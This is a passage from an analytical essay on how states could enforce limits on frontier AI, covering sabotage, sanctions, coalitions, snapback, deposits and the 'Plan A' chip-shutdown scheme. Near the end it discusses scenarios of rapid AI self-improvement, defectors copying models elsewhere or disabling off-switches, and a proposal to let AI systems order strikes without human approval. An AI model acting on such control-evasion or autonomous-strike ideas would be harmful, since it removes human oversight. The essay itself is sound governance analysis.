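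Shared fear of AI makes such an offer more likely. Delaney argues that if China were worried enough about superintelligence to sabotage American projects, it would probably also limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that shared risks such as misuse and misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation. A state that has just broken the limits may be less afraid of AI than other states are, but it still has reason to fear a war.

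The Cuban missile crisis ended in a bargain. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. A similar bargain over AI would end the forbidden project, but it would also reward the state that started it.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq that it feared would produce material for nuclear weapons. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack unanimously but imposed no sanctions on Israel. Iraq then began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

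Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear development in June 2025. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month, and American bombers joined the campaign nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. The fighting stopped after 12 days. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who in the following months could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

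Both cases suggest that a small state without nuclear weapons should take a threat of force seriously. The attackers could act without a broad coalition and expected to withstand the retaliation. The threat would be weaker if a nuclear power had promised to defend the state, or if the data centre belonged to a great power's company.

An attack on an AI project would also have to come early. Israel struck Osirak before the reactor held nuclear fuel, but by 2025 Iran had a stockpile of enriched uranium it could move. A trained model is even easier to hide. Barnett notes that the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that developers routinely save many copies during training. Once copies exist, bombing the data centre would destroy the chips but not necessarily the model, and the state might hide its next project better, as Iraq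 did. A chip cut-off could slow rebuilding.

No state has bombed the weapons facilities of an established nuclear power to end its nuclear programme. American officials considered attacking China's facilities before its first nuclear test in 1964, as did the Soviet Union in 1969, but neither went ahead. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem that states would refrain from attacking an AI project, because bombing factories doesn't remove the danger once a state has a hidden arsenal, whereas attacking an unfinished AI project might. Nuclear weapons also don't protect a country from every attack. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian long-range bombers at their bases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, though the two countries were already at war. Delaney suggests that attacks on American AI sites would likewise seem less outlandish if the United States and China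 were already fighting over Taiwan.

If the United States or China exceeded a training cap by a modest amount, it could expect covert sabotage at most. Its rival would have a stronger reason to use open force if the project seemed close to a decisive advantage, but by then there might be little time left to act. Mazarr warns that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it. A defector would therefore try to make its project look like a minor breach for as long as possible.

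## Sharing the cost of sanctions among several states

Few members of an AI treaty could sabotage a great power's data centres, but most could stop trading with it. If they all did so, the defector would suffer more than if one member acted alone, and no member would bear the whole cost. However, each member would do better still if the others imposed the embargo while it kept trading.

In the earlier example, sanctions costing 100 billion dollars were worth 150 billion to the punishers, because they lowered the forbidden project's chance of success by 15 percentage points. If ten members split the costs and benefits equally, each member that takes part pays 10 billion dollars and lowers the project's chance of success by 1.5 points. This is worth 15 billion to the ten members together, but only 1.5 billion to the member that pays. Each member therefore prefers to stay out, even though each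 would come out 5 billion ahead if all ten took part.

Economists call this the second free-rider problem, in which states observe the limits but leave others to punish the violator. In the first, a state breaks the limits while others observe them. With these numbers, a state would join the sanctions out of self-interest only if it would suffer more than two thirds of the total loss itself.

This may be why one state usually organizes the sanctions. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin 1993) describes how other states free-ride on this leader, which has to use threats or payments to get them to join. Presumably, the United States would lead sanctions against China if China broke the limits, and China would lead them if the United States did.

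### Trading with the defector

A country can also profit from staying out of the sanctions. When some countries stop selling to a defector, the rest face less competition and can charge more. The political scientist Bryan Early uses the term "sanctions-buster" for a country that greatly increases its trade with a state under sanctions.

Early's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) draws on nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. Even one sanctions-buster made the sanctions 30 per cent less likely to succeed in a given year. Foreign aid to the sanctioned state had a smaller effect, with about 230 million dollars in extra aid making success roughly 9 per cent less likely. In the example above, a 30 per cent reduction would lower the expected gain from 150 billion dollars to 105 billion, barely more than the sanctions cost.

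In 2012 the United States and the European Union cut Iran off from much of the international banking system. As Early recounts in *Busted Sanctions*, Iran sold gas to Turkey for lira and used the lira to buy gold, which the sanctions didn't cover. After the trade attracted publicity, couriers began flying the gold to Dubai in their hand luggage, within the legal limit of 50 kilograms a visit, and ships could then take it to Iran. Turkey's gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August.

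Turkey belongs to NATO, and the Emirates had been an American military ally since 1994. Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* analyzed 77 earlier cases and found that close allies of the state imposing sanctions were more likely than other countries to undermine them. *Sanctions Enforcement* quotes Early's explanation that allies cooperate when it costs them little, but use the alliance as cover when they can make a lot of money. The United States therefore gets help most easily from the allies whose help matters least. This is a problem for a chip embargo, which would depend on the few allies that make the memory and the lithography machines.

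MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, requires little help with sanctions from its members. Under Article I, each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties against AI development in states outside the treaty. A member could vote for an embargo, impose none of its own and argue that it had impeded nothing. Drafters could close this gap by listing the goods that every member must withhold and requiring each member to publish its trade with the sanctioned state.

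### Coalitions that fall apart

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) found that when a coalition had no international organization behind it, the more countries cooperated, the less the target conceded.

Drezner tested three possible reasons. Coalitions might form mainly in disputes where the target would never yield, their members might be unable to soften a demand once they had agreed on it, or the coalitions might fall apart. The evidence supported only the last. Smuggling didn't seem to be the main cause of collapse, because larger coalitions imposed higher costs on their targets. More often, governments openly changed their minds, and a target that expected this could wait instead of yielding.

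The grain embargo that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan shows how quickly support for joint sanctions can collapse. Eight days after President Carter announced the embargo, the other main exporters promised not to take advantage of it. Within days, the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent more than the market price, and Argentina withdrew its support. Australia and then Canada began to sell more as well. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

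Coalitions did better when an international organization supported the sanctions. Drezner argues that an organization can compensate the members that lose the most, as the United Nations did for Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Regular meetings reassure each government that the others are still taking part, and a formal mandate helps it resist pressure from exporters at home. Only 24 of the sanctions efforts had such support, so the estimates are rough. By these estimates, a coalition with this support wins more than a single state acting alone only if it attracts at least moderate cooperation.

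Martin's *Coercive cooperation*, a study of 99 cases since 1945, also concluded that institutions help, as does a leader willing to bear heavy costs. A government that has publicly accepted a large loss would be embarrassed to back out, so others can believe that it will continue. An expensive sanction may therefore attract more partners, which complicates the earlier finding that cheap sanctions are easier to sustain. But partners may join because of the dispute rather than the cost, since governments probably accept large losses mainly in disputes that other countries also take seriously.

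Martin mainly studied whether other states join sanctions, which is a separate question from whether the target gives in. *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions* (1995), a review of Martin's book and another, makes this distinction and adds that member states or interest groups can capture an institution. MIRI's Executive Council, led by the United States and China, would be exposed to capture from the start, so it could hold a coalition together much more easily against a smaller state than against either of them.

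### Waiting for enough members

Another solution is for no state to impose sanctions until enough states have joined. Barrett showed in 1997 that trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation if they take effect only above a minimum number of participants.

Take ten equal states, each of which gains 1 a year from trade with each of the others. Observing AI limits costs a state 4 more than it gains from its own restraint, but is worth 1 to each of the other states. Members of the treaty ban all trade with non-members. If $k$ other states have joined, a state that joins keeps $k$ trading partners and a state that stays out keeps $9-k$. It benefits from the others' restraint either way, so it joins if

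$$k - 4 > 9 - k, \quad \text{which means} \quad k > 6.5.$$

| Other states that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | −1 | 6 |
| **6** | 2 | 3 |
| **7** | 3 | 2 |
| **9** | 5 | 0 |

If the ban applied from the first signature, the treaty would never grow. Suppose instead that neither the limits nor the ban takes effect until eight states have signed. States then lose nothing by signing early. The eighth state loses 2 by giving up trade with the two states still outside and 4 from its own restraint, but gains 7 from the restraint of the others, for a net gain of 1. The last two states then join to avoid being shut out.

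Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice report in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* that most international environmental agreements require a minimum level of participation. In their model, states that choose this minimum themselves settle on a partial coalition. Trade bans also become less reliable when countries differ. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) compared two groups of countries with different fuel needs and climate damage, and found that an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

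The ten-state example also assumes that members would carry out the ban. Each member loses 1 for every state it shuts out, so if a state refused to join no matter what, the members would want to resume trading with it.

### Why the Montreal Protocol's ban was credible

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bans its members from trading these chemicals, and products that contain them, with non-members. Members had a reason to enforce this ban. Without it, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, which would have sold the chemicals back to members, a problem economists call leakage. Members would have lost business to foreign factories, and the ozone layer would have been no better protected.

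Keeping those imports out protected members' own efforts and manufacturers. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that this made the threat credible, and that the threat was enough, so members never had to impose the ban. Other conditions were unusually favourable. Substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply, contributing 2.27 billion dollars by July 2007.

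AI limits could cause leakage too. If members capped the size of training runs, developers might move to a country outside the treaty, train larger models there and sell access to customers in member states. AI companies that stayed would have good reason to lobby for a ban on those services. Their customers might lobby against it, because a forbidden model would probably be better than a permitted one. By contrast, a refrigerator without the banned chemicals cools food about as well. An import ban would also put little pressure on a government that wanted the model for its own armed forces.

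Barrett adds that trade restrictions must apply to members that break the rules as well as to states that never join. Otherwise a state could avoid the restrictions by joining and then ignoring the limits.

### Certifying national oversight

In August 2023, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new international organization would certify countries, rather than individual companies or models, if their oversight of civilian AI met a common standard. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country specialized chips.

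Customs officers would find the import rule hard to apply. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also planned to ban goods that were made with the banned chemicals but no longer contained them. They dropped the plan when experts found it impractical. It would be at least as hard to tell whether the designers of an imported car had used an uncertified AI model. A ban on AI services themselves would be easier to enforce.

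States have not created the organization. Researchers still cite the plan, including in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), but governments have mostly written their own rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that these rules often exempt defence and national security, as the European Union's AI Act does. The 2023 plan also covered only civilian AI, so even if every country had adopted it, a state could have kept its certificate while its military trained a model above any cap.

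### A tariff that benefits the punisher

With a uniform tariff, countries don't have to trace how each product was made. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposed that countries with a minimum carbon price put the same small tariff on all imports from countries without one. Foreign sellers bear part of the tariff because they cut their prices to stay in a large market, so a small tariff can leave the importing country better off.

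The tariff solves much of the free-rider problem among punishers, because each member gains from imposing it, whatever the others do. The limit on the number of punishers that arises when states punish by suspending cooperation doesn't apply either, because members keep their carbon price and punish through trade.

Nordhaus modelled whether 15 countries and regions would join a climate club. In one example, the carbon price is 25 dollars a tonne and all high-income countries except the United States have joined. The United States would lose 8.2 billion dollars a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain 44.1 billion if the club imposed a 4 per cent tariff on outsiders.

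| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **Any** | 0% | 0 |
| **$25** | 1% | 9 |
| **$25** | 3% or more | All or nearly all |
| **$50** | 6% | 13 |
| **$100** | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

The model assumes that countries outside the club don't retaliate. Nordhaus would change trade law to forbid retaliation, but a great power that had broken an AI treaty might ignore that law as well. If it put its own tariffs on the members' goods, their gain could easily turn into a loss.

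More demanding limits also need heavier penalties. With a target carbon price of 100 dollars a tonne, most countries would rather pay a medium-sized tariff than cut their emissions, and the average carbon price ends up lower than with a target of 50 dollars. A government hoping to dominate the world with superintelligence would give up much more by complying than a country that cuts its emissions. In the American example, staying out rather than joining reduces trade income by 52.3 billion dollars a year, a loss such a government might willingly accept. A higher tariff would cost it more, but Barrett warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe.

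### A coalition of middle powers

A 2025 proposal combines several of these ideas in a plan for middle powers, countries that can neither win an AI race nor stop one alone. They would form a coalition to press the United States and China, which might not cooperate at first, to accept an inspection system like the one in MIRI's draft.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, states could sign at little cost and without provoking a superpower. Members would then control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. These measures are the easiest to sustain. They slow the forbidden work and protect members' AI companies, though chipmakers would lose sales.

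If a country outside the inspection system moved on to more dangerous AI research, the members would tighten their export controls and then impose targeted sanctions. If it crossed further red lines, they would impose a broad embargo and, finally, full economic isolation. The agreement would tie each response to a red line in advance, and all members would act together. This would make the penalties more predictable and prevent a superpower from avoiding them by intimidating whichever country acted first. In the most extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

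The later steps need a much larger coalition than the first ones. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so a coalition with a fifth would be isolating an economy larger than its own. The plan therefore relies on the coalition growing. As more countries join, staying out becomes more expensive, and eventually each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. If the United States joined after every other country except China, China would be cut off from about five sixths of the world economy.

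Critics object that the coalition might never reach the point of sharing the cost of retaliation, as the plan assumes, because the United States can put pressure on members one at a time and make it attractive for each to leave early. China has its own ways of doing the same. A superpower can also offer rewards. According to Chatham House, a middle power that aligns with one of them on AI may gain guaranteed access to its technology, security and lower costs.

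In the ten-state example, a coalition with only the minimum eight members is fragile. Each member gets 3 by staying and 2 by leaving, so an outside power can win one over by paying it a little more than 1. The other seven would then rather leave too. If all ten states were members, the outside power would have to pay three of them in turn, a little more than 5, 3 and 1, before the rest would leave without payment. The total is about nine times as much, provided that each state expects the others to stay when it considers the offer. A coalition should therefore recruit well beyond its minimum before it starts an expensive embargo.

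The plan's drafters accept the objection and say that their first version didn't address it. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that leave. But the remaining members would have to impose those penalties, at a cost to themselves, on a country they would rather win back. Drezner thinks such threats lack credibility, as other threats do, and that only inducements can keep wavering states in a coalition.

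Inducements can also make a coalition unstable. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries that share a gain of 300 equally and decide by majority. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then offer one of them a better deal. If the coalition compensated members for American or Chinese retaliation, it would therefore need to agree on the formula before the retaliation began.

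The drafters rely mainly on leaders' conviction to hold the coalition together. They concede that a superpower could easily break a coalition with superficial motives, but think it would struggle to tempt leaders who believed that even a successful American superintelligence would end their country's independence. That may be true of leaders who hold this belief firmly, but those leaders would still have to persuade exporters and voters, and a later government might not share it.

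The plan also depends on starting early. If leaders in Washington or Beijing expected superintelligence within two to five years, they might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive lead. The drafters agree that isolation might then fail, but hope it would slow the superpowers' projects while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. Members can share the cost of an embargo, but a nuclear power could respond to an attack by retaliating against a single country.

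## Penalties that start automatically and assets held as security

A shared embargo still depends on what each government decides after a breach. Treaty drafters can leave less to those decisions by making the penalty start automatically unless states agree to stop it, or by having each state put something valuable within the others' reach beforehand.

### A veto that works in reverse

Binding international sanctions usually come from the UN Security Council, where they need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China are both permanent members. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions, so either country could veto a penalty for its own breach. The appeal to the Security Council in MIRI's draft treaty would fail against either of them.

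The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar difficulty, because Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions after an Iranian breach. Under the deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its existing sanctions. Resolution 2231, which the Council passed to support the deal, contained an unusual rule now known as snapback. According to a letter circulated at the United Nations (2025), once a participant reports significant non-performance, the Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions apply again.

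| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| **What the Council votes on** | Imposing sanctions | Continuing the relief |
| **Effect of one veto** | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| **Effect of doing nothing** | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Snapback gives every permanent member the power to block forgiveness, so one unforgiving member is enough to keep the punishment going.

The United States was the first to try to use the rule, in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. It declared in the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 September 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020) that the sanctions were back in force. Most Council members replied that a country outside the deal could not trigger them, and the UN did not restore them.

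France, Germany and the United Kingdom were still in the deal but were slow to act. They opened its dispute procedure in January 2020, when Iran was already exceeding the nuclear limits, and notified the Council only on August 28, 2025, according to a report by the United Nations (2025). Their right to do so was due to expire that October, and they might have waited even longer without that deadline.

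The Council voted on September 19 and 26, according to a statement by Iran's Foreign Ministry that disputes the whole procedure. The first draft resolution would have continued the sanctions relief, and the second would have extended it for six months. Each got only four votes, so both failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on September 27. Even this fast procedure took 30 days, about twice as long as the forbidden training run described earlier.

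The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalize work on ballistic missiles, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026). They also brought back a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to report violations. But the Security Council appoints those experts by consensus, and for a year it could not agree on any, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). In September 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported that China and Russia had rejected the committee's legitimacy and effectively blocked its work (Kossaify, 2026).

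A week later, the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed it. Russia argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on October 18, 2025, so the Council no longer had a legal basis for discussing the matter, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The United Nations treats the sanctions as back in force but acknowledges that several member states reject them.

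The states that have enforced the sanctions are mostly those that wanted them. The European Union and Britain restored their own measures within days. The United States already had sanctions on Iran, and on the day of the veto it sanctioned two companies that it accused of helping Iran reach the international financial system. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the UN sanctions. One model for this body is the team that some governments formed outside the Council after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

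Snapback therefore restarted the sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent, as its drafters intended. Every later step needed a positive decision, which Russia or China could veto. An AI treaty could avoid part of this problem by appointing its inspectors in advance and continuing their mandate unless members voted to end it. But no voting rule could make an unwilling government stop trading with the state that broke the treaty.

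An AI treaty would also have no old sanctions to restore. Its members could write new sanctions into the text and suspend them, with the suspension lapsing unless every member renewed it. The US-China truce over chips and rare earths works roughly like this. One drawback is that a member could refuse to renew the suspension over an unrelated dispute, just as Washington has tied the truce's next extension to rare-earth shipments.

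### Automatic rules that governments undid

American law had an even stricter default in the 1990s. The Glenn Amendment required the president to impose sanctions on any state outside the five recognized nuclear powers that tested a nuclear weapon, and gave the president no general power to waive them. The nearly certain threat of sanctions did not deter India, which tested weapons in May 1998, or Pakistan, which tested later that month. The United States then cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to both countries, as the law required.

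The ban on credit also covered guarantees that helped foreign buyers pay for American crops, and Pakistan was a major customer for wheat from the Pacific Northwest. Congress exempted farm exports in July, nine weeks after India's first test, and no senator voted against the exemption. In October it allowed the president to waive most of the other sanctions for a year, and President Clinton soon waived many of them. President Bush lifted nearly all the rest in September 2001, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

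Only people in the punishing state could cancel this rule, and the first exception went to Americans who were losing sales. A national law that automatically banned trade with a state that broke AI limits could lose its force just as quickly. If the same ban were part of a treaty, changing it would at least require the other members' agreement.

The European Union's members agreed to a Stability and Growth Pact that limits government deficits to 3 per cent of GDP and sets out steps that can end in fines. In November 2003 the European Commission recommended moving France and Germany one step closer to a fine. The finance ministers had to approve this by a qualified majority, and each of the two countries could vote on the other's case but not its own. The recommendations did not get that majority, and the ministers put both procedures on hold.

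The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004 because the ministers had no power to order it. The court did not require them to adopt the recommendations, however, and in 2005 the governments loosened the rules. Even if an AI agreement barred a state that broke the limits from judging its own case, two such states could still protect each other.

In 2011 the EU changed its rules so that a fine the Commission proposes for a euro-area country takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. The first serious test came in 2016, after the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers did not overturn this. The reform had made it hard for ministers to cancel a proposed fine, but the decision to forgive a country had moved to the Commission.

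Resolution 2231 reduced this risk by letting any of the six states other than Iran trigger the sanctions. If each of six states would independently act on a breach with a probability of 20 per cent, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.8^6 = 74\%.$$

The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If each of six states has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly triggering the penalty in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 6 per cent. Allies tend to decide together, as the three European governments did, so adding more of them helps less than the formula implies.

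The Kyoto Protocol had a penalty that followed from a formula. A state that emitted too much between 2008 and 2012 had to make up the excess in the next period and cut a further 30 per cent of it. An excess of 100 million tonnes would cost it 130 million tonnes of later cuts. If a tonne costs the same to cut in both periods, and $\delta$ is the value today of a benefit one five-year period away, this deters a state only if

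$$1.3\,\delta \geq 1, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \geq 0.77.$$

A government that discounts the future by more than about 5.4 per cent a year would prefer to emit now and repay later, even if it intended to repay. It might also escape repayment by demanding a looser next target to offset the penalty, since every state had to agree to its own target.

Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol before it could be penalized for missing its emissions target. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they had risen well above that level. In December 2011 its environment minister announced the withdrawal and said that meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. Canada would have found it harder to escape a penalty taken from money it had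 already handed over.

### Hostages and deposits

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson applied the old practice of exchanging hostages to business contracts. A supplier may hesitate to build a factory that serves only one buyer, because the buyer could cancel its order. If the buyer also makes an investment that it would lose by cancelling, the supplier has less to fear. In an AI agreement, a hostage would be an asset that the other side could seize or disable if the owner broke the limits.

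The holder of a hostage, here an asset posted as security, may keep it even if the state that posted it has complied. Williamson illustrated how to reduce this risk with a king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage. He advised offering the ugly one, because the captor would be less tempted to keep her. But a holder that gains nothing from keeping an asset also has little reason to refuse when a state that broke the limits asks for it back.

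The two-state game gives a range of hostage values that avoids both problems. Suppose A's hostage is worth $h$ to B and the discount factor is 0.9. If B seizes the hostage without cause and the agreement collapses, B's future payoff falls from 30 to 10, so B will not seize it if $h$ is below 20. After a real breach, B can keep the hostage while both states return to compliance, and it prefers to do so if $h$ is above zero, unless A offers more than $h$ to get it back. If $h$ is small, A can buy the hostage back for little, which weakens deterrence.

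*Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes a scheme in which each player pays a deposit to a third party before anyone contributes to the common project. If any player refuses, the others get their money back and the scheme lapses, so paying first is safe. If all of them pay, each player recovers its deposit by contributing its share. Nobody has to collect a fine from a defector, because the third party already holds the money.

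For AI limits, let $G$ be the gain from a breach, $D$ the deposit and $p$ the chance that a defector loses it. If the defector keeps its gain even when the others catch it, a breach does not pay as long as

$$pD \geq G, \quad \text{which means} \quad D \geq \frac{G}{p}.$$

The chance $p$ combines several steps. Inspectors have to detect the breach, the treaty body has to rule against the defector, and the holder has to keep the money. For a breach that would gain 300 billion dollars, the smallest sufficient deposit would be:

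| Chance of detection | Chance of an adverse ruling | Chance the holder keeps the money | $p$ | Smallest deposit, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 75% | 50% | 30% | 1,000 |
| **80%** | 75% | 100% | 60% | 500 |
| **80%** | 100% | 100% | 80% | 375 |

Making forfeiture automatic halves the deposit in this example, because the holder can no longer decide to be lenient.

A hostage could also fix the weakness in Gan's model of a pause, where a defector that is caught could offer to stop. By Gan's figures, a successful breach gains 0.7. If monitoring has a 32 per cent chance of exposing the breach in time, the threat of losing a hostage worth about 1.5 would deter it, even if the other country imposed no other penalty.

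Assets held as security deter a state only if it believes it could lose them. Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The reserves had already been held where these governments could freeze them, but this did not deter Russia, which either had not expected to lose them or thought the invasion was worth the loss.

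Money is poor security if a state hopes to dominate the world by breaking the limits, because no state could deposit enough to match that gain. Compute is better security because losing it costs the state money and also makes the forbidden project less likely to succeed.

### Chips that a rival can switch off

The AI Futures Project has built a proposal around this idea. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence until 2040. The two countries prohibit rapid self-improvement by AI and make frontier research public, but continue to build data centres. According to *Introducing Plan A*, they also jointly control the supply of new chips and send all chips to data centres that both can audit.

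The new data centres would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

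The plan's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", which means each country can destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal begins. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, described two methods in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival government. The countries would also build the new data centres where the rival's troops could reach them, in case somebody found a way around the codes.

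| Asset | Location | Who can disable it |
|---|---|---|
| **New American data centres** | Mongolia | China, by withholding codes or sending troops |
| **New Chinese data centres** | Canada | The United States, by the same means |
| **New chip factories and robots** | Special zones | The rival, by force |
| **Chips equal to each country's stock before the deal** | Storage | Neither rival under this scheme |

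Kokotajlo expects data centre staff to destroy their own chips if foreign troops are about to seize them, so neither side would get them. The host countries would also gain some power over the chips. Kokotajlo thinks money, jobs and a say in how AI develops would attract willing hosts. If Canada or Mongolia refused, Kokotajlo would pick another country.

Withholding a code places almost no direct burden on the punisher, which loses no exports, needs no allies and kills nobody. By contrast, an attack on existing data centres in Northern Virginia would mean firing missiles at the outskirts of Washington. Kokotajlo wants the destruction of compute to be "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp".

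The codes also make the penalty the default, because the chips stop working unless the rival sends the codes. But a government would probably send them automatically, around the clock. Someone would then have to decide to stop them after a breach, so the default would again be no penalty.

### When the other side retaliates

If China switched off America's new chips, America would very likely switch off China's, because otherwise China would have all of its new compute while America had only its stored chips. A country that imposes this penalty must therefore expect to lose its own new data centres, so a penalty that would otherwise do it little harm becomes extremely damaging to it.

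Davidson argues that fear of retaliation undermines the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under Plan A, that fear would protect a defector by discouraging other countries from destroying its chips.

Suppose that each side has new compute worth $H$ within the other's reach. Deterrence requires $H$ to be at least $G/p$, as with a deposit. But by the earlier cost test for sanctions, the punisher acts only if its own loss is smaller than its expected gain, $L\,\Delta q$. Both conditions hold only if

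$$\frac{G}{p} \leq H < L\,\Delta q.$$

With a gain of 300 billion dollars and a $p$ of 60 per cent, $H$ must be at least 500 billion. If success would cost the punisher 4 trillion dollars and switching off the chips would lower the chance of success from 60 to 10 per cent, $H$ must be below 2 trillion. Compute worth 1 trillion on each side would therefore support the agreement. At 5 trillion, a defector would have much more to lose but no reason to expect the punisher to act.

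Under Plan A, $H$ would rise every year as more of the economy came to depend on AI. Forethought points out that a defector could quickly rebuild its compute if it still had its factories and robots, so the punisher would have to destroy those as well as the chips, and would lose its own factories and robots too. By the later years of the plan, these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia's lobbying persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against carrying out this punishment.

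Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge and told 80,000 Hours that this is intentional. If destroying compute cost little, a great power could threaten to do it over a tariff. A high cost restricts the threat to projects so frightening that a country would rather lose much of its economy than let them continue. Governments would use ordinary pressure, such as tariffs, for anything less.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear of extortion, but the kind of defector described earlier, which keeps its breach looking minor, could still exploit it. Kokotajlo accepts that the threat could fail. A future American president might be convinced that a path to superintelligence was safe, while other governments were worried, but not enough to destroy the data centres. The United States would then call their bluff. Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present race, because the world would have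 had several years to study the danger first.

The losses might also be unequal. In Plan A, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Of the stored chips that would survive, the United States has 80 per cent and China has 8 per cent. China's compute would therefore fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth. China would be reluctant to punish an American breach, while the United States might be tempted to destroy the compute even if there had been no breach. Critics of the plan say that China might be the one tempted if its economy turned out to depend less on AI chips. In either case, a country could gain from a breakdown that left it poorer but further ahead of its rival.

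Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems make the decision as the amount of compute grows. They would bomb the data centres without human approval when they detected a violation. That would make the threat credible at any value of $H$, but few governments would let a rival's software decide this, and false alarms would be very expensive. If each side had 5 trillion dollars of compute at risk and the system had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, each would expect to lose 50 billion dollars a year.

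The codes allow a milder response, because a chip that stopped for lack of a code could presumably start again once the codes resumed. A punisher could switch off a tenth of the defector's chips for a month while inspectors investigated. A mistake would do limited damage, and if the defector retaliated in kind, the punisher would lose the use of a tenth of its own chips for a month. The defector could still negotiate its return to the agreement, but it would not recover the lost computing time.

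### Disputed breaches and hidden chips

Critics of Plan A object that governments would learn of a dangerous AI project from experts who disagree. Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. The plan's main protection against this is to publish the research logs of frontier data centres as the work happens. Competing companies could read them and would have an incentive to point out risks in one another's work. This might work better than occasional inspections, but a government that wanted to avoid losing its compute could always find an expert who was less alarmed.

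Detection would also have to be extremely fast. Davidson warns that a delay of days could let an intelligence explosion finish, or give the defector time to copy its model elsewhere before losing the data centre. The defector might also have secretly disabled the off switches and prepared to fly in troops to defend the site. Davidson would bar each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres.

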